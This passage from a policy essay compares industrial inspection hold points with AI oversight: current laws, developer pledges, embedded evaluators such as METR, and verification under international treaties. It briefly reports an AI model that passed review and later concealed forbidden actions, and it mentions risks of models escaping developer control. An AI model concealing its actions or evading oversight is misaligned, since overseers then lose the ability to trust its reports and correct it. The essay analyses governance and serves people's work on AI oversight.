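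A reactor is a better guide than a tank because it becomes dangerous before the customer receives anything. Southern Nuclear needed the NRC's finding before it could load fuel at Vogtle 3, which it did about nine months before the plant entered commercial operation. An AI model likewise becomes more dangerous once staff give it access to company systems and real work. It may then act on those systems, and the developer may use it to help train the next model, whether or not it is ever released to the public.

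The Zero Energy test suits this earlier point. AISI warns that its results don't describe public use, because the safeguards were off. Staff inside a company may work with fewer safeguards than customers, and a thief who stole the weights could run them with none. For those situations, evaluators should measure the model's full ability.

Waiting until public release to evaluate a model also gives the developer more reason to resist a bad result. By then its staff may have relied on the model for months, and the company may have promised it to customers. An inspector who objected before anyone depended on the model would be asking the developer to give up much less.

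There are good arguments against an earlier hold. Developers produce many internal versions, and fully evaluating each one would overwhelm any inspectorate. Some faults appear only in use, as Anthropic found when Claude Mythos Preview passed its 24-hour review and later concealed forbidden actions. Enforcement is also difficult. Among the challenges for an approval scheme, Salvador lists unsanctioned deployment first, including deployment inside the company. Scher and Thiergart write that intelligence agencies may notice a powerful model from its economic effects, but could easily miss one that a developer uses for AI research or cyber operations, two of the uses that matter most.

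The first two objections affect the scope of the hold more than its position. A developer has to run a model to test it, so use in an isolated environment should need no release. The hold should apply when staff first give a new model real work, credentials or open internet access. Later versions could get a shorter check unless their abilities had risen sharply. The inspector could first release the model to a small, monitored group to catch faults that appear only in use. Reactor operators similarly raise the power in steps after loading fuel and test the plant at each step.

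Enforcement is harder to fix, because a hold on internal use depends on access logs, unannounced visits and staff who are willing to report a breach. But an honest developer would obey the hold, and one that broke it would have to hide the breach from many of its own employees.

The main hold point therefore belongs before the model's first internal use with real access. It should include tests of what the model can do without safeguards and how it behaves when it can take actions. A second, narrower hold point should come before public release, when the inspector confirms that the model is still the one on record and tests the filters, tools and system prompt that customers will get. If a government could staff only one, the earlier would usually be the better choice for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer can withdraw a faulty public service, but it can't reverse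 what a model has already done with employees' passwords. The hold before release matters more for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because nobody can recall the copies.

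## Which current AI rules and commitments can stop work

The most useful hold point for an AI model comes before staff first give it real work, credentials or open internet access. No rule or commitment in the table below makes a developer wait for an outsider's consent at that stage. Several seem to, but a rule can require extensive testing and still let the developer continue whatever the tests find.

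Three questions help to sort current AI rules and commitments: whether the rule forbids the developer to continue, who decides whether it may, and what happens if the inspector does not respond (the default rule). The last column is an inference from the answers. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones.

| Rule or commitment | Must work wait? | Who decides | If the inspector is silent | Nearest industrial type |
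|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | No | Developer, unless the European Commission steps in | Launch goes ahead | Review point, with a stop order in reserve |
| California and New York frontier laws | No | Developer | Launch goes ahead | Review point |
| China's rules for public AI services | Yes, before public launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | In practice, launch waits | Hold point |
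| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Only after a government order | Government | Work goes ahead | Review point, with a stop order in reserve |
| Government power to block, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive | Only after a government order | Government | Work goes ahead | Stop order |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from the same proposal | Yes, for one use of the model | An agency may extend the wait | That use may begin when the period ends | Close to a witness point |
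| Anthropic's own 14-day wait | Yes, for one use of the model | Anthropic | No outside inspector | Waiting period |
| White House Accord, a pledge by AI companies | No | Developer | Work goes ahead | Surveillance, at most |
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | No | Anthropic | Work goes ahead | Surveillance |

A stop order halts work that could otherwise continue without approval, as when the NRC stopped work at the Zimmer nuclear plant in 1982. The authority has to find the problem, reach a decision and defend it. If an inspectorate has too few staff to do this quickly, the job continues in the meantime, whereas at a hold point the job would wait for the inspectorate.

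### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Beam's pretraining used about a third of that, although its reinforcement learning could have brought the total close to the threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computation in advance, the notice can arrive before training starts, but the developer can start without waiting for a reply.

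Developers can meet the extra duties by following a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that summer, and Meta declined. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers are expected to run light tests during development at "trigger points", which they define by measures such as time, training computation, stage of development or who has access to the model. A developer could set a trigger point at every doubling of computation, or just before staff start to use the model.

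A trigger point gives no outsider the right to attend the tests. The developer chooses the points, runs the tests, reads the results and continues without notifying anyone. In a tank workshop, these would be the manufacturer's own checks, for which the inspection plan leaves the buyer's column blank.

The Code does commit signatories to stop developing, selling or using a model unless they judge its large-scale risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. Because the company releases this hold itself, as under Appendix B, the hold has the same weakness that showed up in the troubled US nuclear projects of the 1980s.

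Signatories also send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before the regulator has the full report. Launch doesn't depend on the AI Office reading either version.

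The Commission's stronger powers date from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can stop sales, and could work quickly for a model on the developer's own servers, but the Commission can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The powers also apply mainly to models on the market, so they are poorly suited to a model that staff are using inside the company.

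### California and New York

California's frontier law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release each new frontier model, a report on it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, notes that New York law also requires published frameworks and reports on new models. The amended New York act applies from January 2027. Neither state requires developers to seek approval.

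New York came closer to a hold point. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that ban would not have been a hold point, because the developer would have judged the risk and the state would have had to go to court to stop a release. The governor agreed to a version without the ban.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework includes a promise to pause after a certain test result, the state can therefore punish the developer for carrying on. But the developer can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore remove the promise after a bad result, much as a contractor could avoid breaching a hold point if allowed to amend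 the inspection plan after a weld failed its X-ray. The maximum penalty is also small, at little more than a third of the $2.75 million cost of computing for Olmo 3.

One part of the California law covers internal deployment. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that worked as quickly as Reflection did on Beam could train a model and start using it internally between two summaries.

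### China

China has the clearest legal hold point on AI models. Measures in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence opinion. Officials take this to include most chatbots. In practice, a company waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China to register its service before launching it. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so a hold before launch can evidently be applied to many models.

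The Chinese system also has numerical acceptance criteria, which are rare in AI rules. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 98 percent must be acceptable. They also ask the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. On a separate set of questions that it should answer, it must refuse no more than 5 percent, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses everything. A national standard with similar tests followed in 2025.

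A sample of 300 is fairly small for this purpose. A model that really refuses 93 percent of such questions would still reach the 95 percent mark about one time in ten, so a developer allowed several attempts would probably pass. Answering one forbidden question in 20 might be tolerable if the answer is a rude joke, but not if it explains how to make a nerve agent.

China has shown that a government can make AI companies wait, but its criteria deal mainly with what a model may say, starting with politics. They were not designed to test whether a model can break into a network or hide its actions from its developer. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, including models deployed internally.

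### Proposals in Washington

The United States has several competing ideas for a federal law. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) published an annotated copy of a framework from OpenAI. The framework would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, and make it the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The institute argues in its annotations that OpenAI's list of obligations is a sequence with unstated prerequisites. A pressure test has a similar prerequisite, because nobody can hold a tank for the test until someone has agreed on the pressure.

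The framework's effect would depend heavily on what happens when CAISI misses a deadline. If the developer could then ship, and CAISI had no power to block a release, the evaluation would be a witness point, even if the tests were demanding. Understaffing at CAISI would then favour the developer, just as understaffing at England's Building Safety Regulator would have favoured builders if they could have started work whenever the regulator missed its deadline.

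Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers in October. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must be foreseeable and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

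Periodic assessments aren't tied to any stage of the work, so a developer could train and release a model between them. The burden of proof is also the reverse of the one in a workshop. A welding inspector can refuse a weld with a crack longer than the Code allows without showing that deaths are imminent. Under the draft, the government would have to show something close to that before it could stop a release. California uses almost the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion, to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to limit what the government may prevent.

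Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic defended the bill in a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, saying it followed proposals the company had made publicly since June. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

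Six weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. That is the right moment for a hold point, but the company would do the assessment itself, and Amodei does not suggest that anyone else must accept it before the company goes ahead.

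The government would be able to block releases, internal training and internal use that presented an "unacceptable risk to the public". That wording is much broader than the imminent danger in the October draft, but the power is still a stop order. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This is reasonable, but the process takes time, and the model would stay in use unless the law also let the government suspend it in the meantime.

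The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much greater slowdown, responded to the essay in detail. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the group supports the power to block, although it expects contested judgment calls because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. It prefers this power to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But it would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. One advantage of a cap is that an inspector can compare computation used with computation allowed, while "unacceptable risk" has no agreed measure.

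Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and adds that liability isn't enough on its own. Under construction contracts, contractors likewise remain liable for defects that an inspector overlooked.

### The delay from a waiting period

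The speed limit in Amodei's proposal applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

If the agency does nothing, the developer may go ahead when the period ends. The proposal therefore resembles a witness point in South Australia. It would work as a check only if the agency had the staff to test the model in time.

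Delay is much of the purpose of a hold point here, whereas in industry it is a drawback. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much each wait would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

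The estimates come from wide ranges. Those for the longer wait also rest on the assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls that assumption generous, and a law that covered only significantly better models would presumably achieve less. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

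The delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the company continues its research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A much simpler calculation gives a rough idea of the result. Suppose the pace of progress would double every six months if the company used each new model immediately. With a 60-day wait, researchers always work with a slightly weaker model, and the doubling time rises to about 7¼ months. Three doublings then take nearly 22 months instead of 18. With a 14-day wait, they take about 19. The total delay can exceed the wait because the loss builds up from one generation to the next.

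In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his hope that an extra year or two before critical abilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but conclude that the waiting period would not provide that much time. Lifland likes the method but wants a longer wait, and he doubts that any slowdown within one country could last long enough. His group would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

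### Anthropic's own waits

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for research aimed at improving the abilities of future models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The pledge does not restrict other internal uses, so staff could still give the model credentials and ordinary work on the first day. It restrains the automation of AI research but does not replace a hold before internal deployment.

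Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving abilities. Much of a developer's work has more than one purpose. For example, better software for running experiments helps both safety researchers and the people building the next model. If a pledge has no outside inspector, there is no obvious way to settle such cases.

Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous levels of ability. Six 14-day waits would delay development by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. But 14 days would allow far longer trials than the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. The wait would be more useful if the company committed to completing a set list of tests in that time.

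A stricter example is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to protect the weights better before the run. This is a hold point before pretraining, where the security case for one is strongest. But Anthropic set the standard and will also decide when it has met it.

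Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week hold delays the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. That is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a company can give up a good part of its lead without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. And if the weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November, the hold will also have improved security, which an estimate of delay doesn't measure.

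### Pledges and company frameworks

In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A partner may get to see a great deal, but the pledge does not oblige a company to wait for the partner's consent. The Accord is therefore a basis for surveillance at most, unless a company agrees to more in its contract with the evaluator.

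Company safety frameworks are more specific. A typical framework names levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards the company should have in place for a model that reaches each level. This looks like a hold point with acceptance criteria. Its weakness is that the company usually decides for itself whether a model has reached a level.

Outside reviewers can dispute such a decision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

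At a hold point, a disagreement like this would have held up the work until someone resolved it. METR published its view on 5 November, about 16 weeks after the date of the models it concerned. By then the people who might have acted on the warning were dealing with newer models.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

METR's review was part of a larger project that gave it unusually close access to a developer. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computation, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. They took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse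 data.

METR's access did not let it freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). In mid-October Anthropic announced what it calls employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

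In an inspection plan, METR's work would be surveillance, because its staff watch and ask questions while the job continues. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators inside the company can follow how it trains models and makes decisions, check that it keeps its safety commitments, identify blind spots and report incidents. Stopping work isn't among these tasks, and Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

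Surveillance produced information that outsiders could not have obtained. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. When METR included other developers' models in the comparison, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from Anthropic's internal models make the acceleration much easier to see than public scores do.

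The public can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

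Those terms were better than earlier ones. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a lighter review released in October. It made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change. The later team lost most of its best evidence despite having stronger rights, but it had also seen far more sensitive material.

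Redaction does more damage here than it would in a factory. Few outsiders read a boiler inspector's notes, but the inspector can keep the boiler where it is by refusing to sign. METR can't stop Anthropic's work that way. It can influence the company by persuading its staff or telling the public, and Anthropic controls how much evidence the public sees. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

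Anthropic's reasons for keeping some control deserve weight. The company said in its October announcement that information relevant to safety can also help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive, and that evaluators with deep access can share reasoned conclusions without publishing everything. A developer that expected its training methods to be published would probably let evaluators see much less. But the same information, such as how fast a company's models are improving and why, can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk.

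Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, after their leaders had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. That could prevent leaks, but staff may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. The rule for US reactor operators is nearly the opposite, since their staff may not warn others that an NRC inspector has arrived.

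The developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR goes further and refuses payment, which most inspection firms could not afford to do. Accenture, which Anthropic announced as a partner in September, also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

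A more basic objection is that AI evaluators have few acceptance criteria, the standards that industrial inspectors check work against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, still thinks outside evaluators are valuable.

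This is a reason to be cautious about giving METR a general power to halt Anthropic's work. A team of six with no agreed criteria could stop a harmless model, or hesitate to stop a dangerous one because it couldn't point to a broken rule. A narrower power would avoid much of this risk. An evaluator could have the right to add a hold point, as Transport for NSW does, when it believes a model has crossed one of the company's own thresholds. The model would then get no new permissions until the company had answered in writing and a named outsider had accepted the answer.

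## Who may release a hold in an agreement between states

The buyer of an air tank can refuse to sign at a hold point, but then has to wait longer for the tank, which discourages refusals without a good reason. A state that inspects a rival's AI developer doesn't want the model, and every week the developer waits gives the inspecting state's own developers a week to catch up.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the treaty set no deadline, an inspector could use up nearly all of that lead by adding six weeks at each of four hold points, without breaking any rule.

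The developer's own government, by contrast, may be too willing to release a hold, because passing the model may give it an advantage over its rival. A buyer has no such incentive, because it ends up with a bad tank if its inspector passes a bad weld.

### Holds on shipments to Iraq

Under the UN sanctions on Iraq, states with an interest in delay could withhold a release. From December 1996 Iraq could sell oil and buy civilian goods with the proceeds, but a committee of Security Council members reviewed the contracts. Any member could delay a contract indefinitely, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002). In one week the committee released contracts worth $42 million and put others worth $238.4 million on hold, which brought the total on hold to about $3.7 billion (UN News' *Iraq*).

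The United States placed the most holds. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, attributes this to an unusually thorough US review, which looked for goods that Iraq could divert to military use. *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2001) accuses the United States and Britain of using "the flimsiest of grounds". The reasons that members usually gave, missing specifications and possible military use, fit either account. An inspector at an AI developer could likewise keep asking questions about the training data, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was caution or a pretext.

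In May 2002 the Security Council changed the default rule. Under the procedures in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002), experts had 10 working days to check whether an application included military or related items. If they found a listed item, it went to the committee, which had another 10. If either group failed to act in time, the application counted as approved. The committee had to decide within about ten weeks, including time for registration and for the supplier to challenge the experts' finding, unless somebody asked for more information. The committee could still refuse an item, but it had to explain why.

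The reform also let members stop a single objectionable item, when previously they had to stop the whole shipment. But the holds had only ever covered goods that suppliers declared. GAO estimates that Iraq earned $6.6 billion outside UN control between 1997 and 2001, which it could spend on goods nobody had approved. Slow releases under an AI treaty might similarly encourage states to train models at undeclared sites.

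### Four ways to assign the release

Suppose a developer in one state, the host, is ready to start a large training run that a treaty allows, and inspectors from a rival state are at the data centre. The table covers what would happen if an inspector withheld consent to gain time, and if the host started the run without consent. It is an analysis of the incentives, not a summary of any proposal.

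| Who releases the hold | Inspector withholds consent in bad faith | Host goes ahead without consent |
|---|---|---|
| The rival state | The host knows the same day but can't prove the motive. It can refuse releases in return. | The rival's inspectors know within hours. The rival can protest, impose sanctions or resume its own restricted work. |
| An international body | Member states learn of it when the body reports, probably within weeks. The host can appeal to the governing board. | Inspectors know within hours, but the board may need weeks to agree on a penalty. |
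| The host's regulator, with the rival as witness | The rival can only record an objection, which both governments see that day. Work continues. | The rival sees within hours that there is no signature. The regulator can order a private developer to stop. |
| Nobody, because listed evidence releases it automatically | The inspector can only dispute whether the evidence is complete, which a neutral clerk or a computer could often settle in a day. | Missing evidence is obvious at once, but forged evidence may never come to light. |

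Letting the rival state release the hold provides the fastest information but the weakest protection against delay. Retaliation deters delay only if both states have similar amounts to lose, and a state with ten runs waiting would suffer more from mutual refusals than a state with two.

An international inspector has less to gain from delay than a rival state does, and it can publish its reasons for other states to judge. But rival states may sit on the inspecting body's board, and boards are slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, requested a special inspection in North Korea in February 1993. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea refused, the agency's board found it in breach on 1 April, and the Security Council called on it to comply on 11 May. North Korea still did not comply. Reflection could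 have pretrained Beam at least three times between the February request and the Council's call.

Such a body would also take time to build. Belfield proposes an IAEA for AI but treats on-site inspection as a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after its founding. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* acknowledges that it can be hard to find a third party that every side trusts.

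If the host's regulator releases the hold, the rival can't delay the run, but the regulator may sign too readily. The rival's inspector would see the same evidence and could tell other governments that the signature was unjustified. If the host's government ordered the run, the regulator would be unlikely to stop it, so the rival would have to rely on protests, sanctions or leaving the treaty.

Automatic release, as in the Iraq reform, is the best way to deal with bad-faith delay. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check that notice before granting access. Such a check could work well for a simple document, but a treaty between rivals would need evidence that a state couldn't forge.

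The tools to produce that evidence are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. In a 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

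### Relying on a signature in shipping

Governments have long accepted ship safety certificates signed by inspectors whom another country chose. The flag state, where the ship is registered, is responsible for certifying it under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Most flag states delegate much of this work to classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, which also write technical rules for ships.

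While a yard builds the ship, the society's surveyor attends the hold and witness points in the inspection and test plan and makes unscheduled checks, which the societies call patrols. The society then issues safety certificates on the flag state's behalf. The flag state is still accountable to other governments for the quality of the surveys, even if none of its officials has seen the ship.

When the ship reaches a foreign port, the port state normally has to accept a valid certificate. If its inspectors have clear grounds to believe that the ship doesn't match the certificate, they can detain it until the owner corrects the problem. The convention also entitles a ship to compensation for undue detention or delay. An AI treaty could similarly require a state to pay compensation if its inspectors delayed a run without good reason. A neutral party would have to decide what counted as a good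 reason.

In shipping, a classification society's signature lets a ship sail, but another state can still check the ship in its own port. These checks matter because the shipowner pays the society and can switch to another society. In 2002 the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain with valid certificates from the American Bureau of Shipping. Spain sued the society in New York and lost, so a state that relies on someone else's signature may have no claim against the signer if that signature was wrong.

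Applied to AI, the host's regulator would take the place of the flag state, and an evaluator that both countries recognised would take that of the society. But a ship has to enter foreign ports to earn money, while a developer can train and use a model without the model leaving the host's territory. The rival would therefore need access to the data centre, whereas a port state does not need access to the shipyard. The convention also exempts warships, and a government may see its most capable AI models as more like warships than tankers.

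### The case for a witness point

A treaty could combine an ordinary witness point with a duty to admit any inspector who comes, so that the host would break the agreement by refusing entry. Inspectors can report a refusal without understanding the model.

Refusing entry is also stronger evidence of cheating than starting work without a release. Suppose that one host in ten is cheating, and that 80 percent of cheating hosts defy the inspection. If rivals often withhold releases unfairly, perhaps 30 percent of honest hosts will lose patience and start without one. A host that starts without a release is then only 23 percent likely to be cheating. An honest host has much less reason to defy the inspection at a witness point, because the inspector can't stop the run. If only 5 percent of honest hosts refuse entry, a host that refuses is 64 percent likely to be cheating. These figures are invented,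 but the difference will be large wherever rivals often withhold releases unfairly.

The United States and the Soviet Union used witness points under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. US inspectors observed each Soviet elimination, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Both governments had already agreed to destroy the missiles, so the inspectors had little need for the power to stop the work.

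American inspectors also watched the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They had an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to determine whether a missile leaving by rail was of a banned type. The two governments authorised the equipment in December 1989 (FAS), but in March 1990 they disagreed about whether it was ready for use (Lifflander 2015, The Moscow Times).

On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let it go through the scanner. By agreement, it stayed in a building under constant American observation while the governments talked. On 9 March Soviet officials removed it, and two more missiles left without a scan. The inspectors photographed the first missile and had its canister opened, and they inspected the other two railcars by hand. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then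 spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedure, and the scanner was working by the end of the month (FAS).

The inspectors were standing beside the railcar, so officials in Washington did not have to infer from satellite pictures that something had gone wrong. The dispute was also narrow enough for engineers to settle. However, both governments wanted the treaty to survive, and relations between the United States and China may be worse when a similar dispute arises over AI.

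A breach can destroy evidence permanently even when it is visible, as happened in North Korea in 1994. The IAEA wanted to examine the fuel from a reactor to find out whether the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. The agency proposed a way of removing the fuel that would preserve the evidence, according to a history on a United Nations website. That May, North Korea hastily removed the fuel in a way that made the check impossible. The Security Council's president responded on 30 May and the IAEA's board on 10 June, but nobody could recover the evidence.

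AI developers can avoid this problem by depositing evidence before the work continues. If a treaty required a hash of each checkpoint and a copy sealed by both states, inspectors could test the model later even if the host kept them out during the run. A host that refused to deposit the copy would also reveal its breach before it had done much training.

A witness point is still the wrong choice if the next step could cause irreversible harm, such as publishing dangerous weights or training an AI that nobody can control, the danger that most concerns Scher and colleagues. In those cases a hold is worth the risk of bad-faith delay, but the treaty should set a deadline for giving reasons and allow an appeal to someone other than the rival.

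### The release in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than people until it can be made safely. Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run inspections. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model took just over that amount, so the ban would cover some fairly modest models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

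| Step in the draft | Who must agree | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | US and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing | The run can't start |
| Moving AI chips, after 14 days' notice | The technical body, while inspectors may watch | The chips stay where they are |
| Keeping an emergency change to a limit | The United States and China | The change lapses after 30 days |
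| Inspecting a suspected site | The United States and China | No inspection takes place |

Training approval is a hold point that inspectors from both countries must release. Either country's inspector may refuse or demand changes, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. Scher and colleagues want to postpone advanced AI, possibly for decades, so they may see little harm in a delayed training run. But a state that expected its rival to block permitted work would have less reason to join the treaty or stay in it.

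A host that went ahead without a release could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware. Under the draft, states must assume that unauthorised development that violates the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. The host could instead complain that the refusal to release the hold was unfair, and the other state would have to answer within five days. If that failed, the complaint would go to a council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so the state accused of acting in bad faith could block the remedy.

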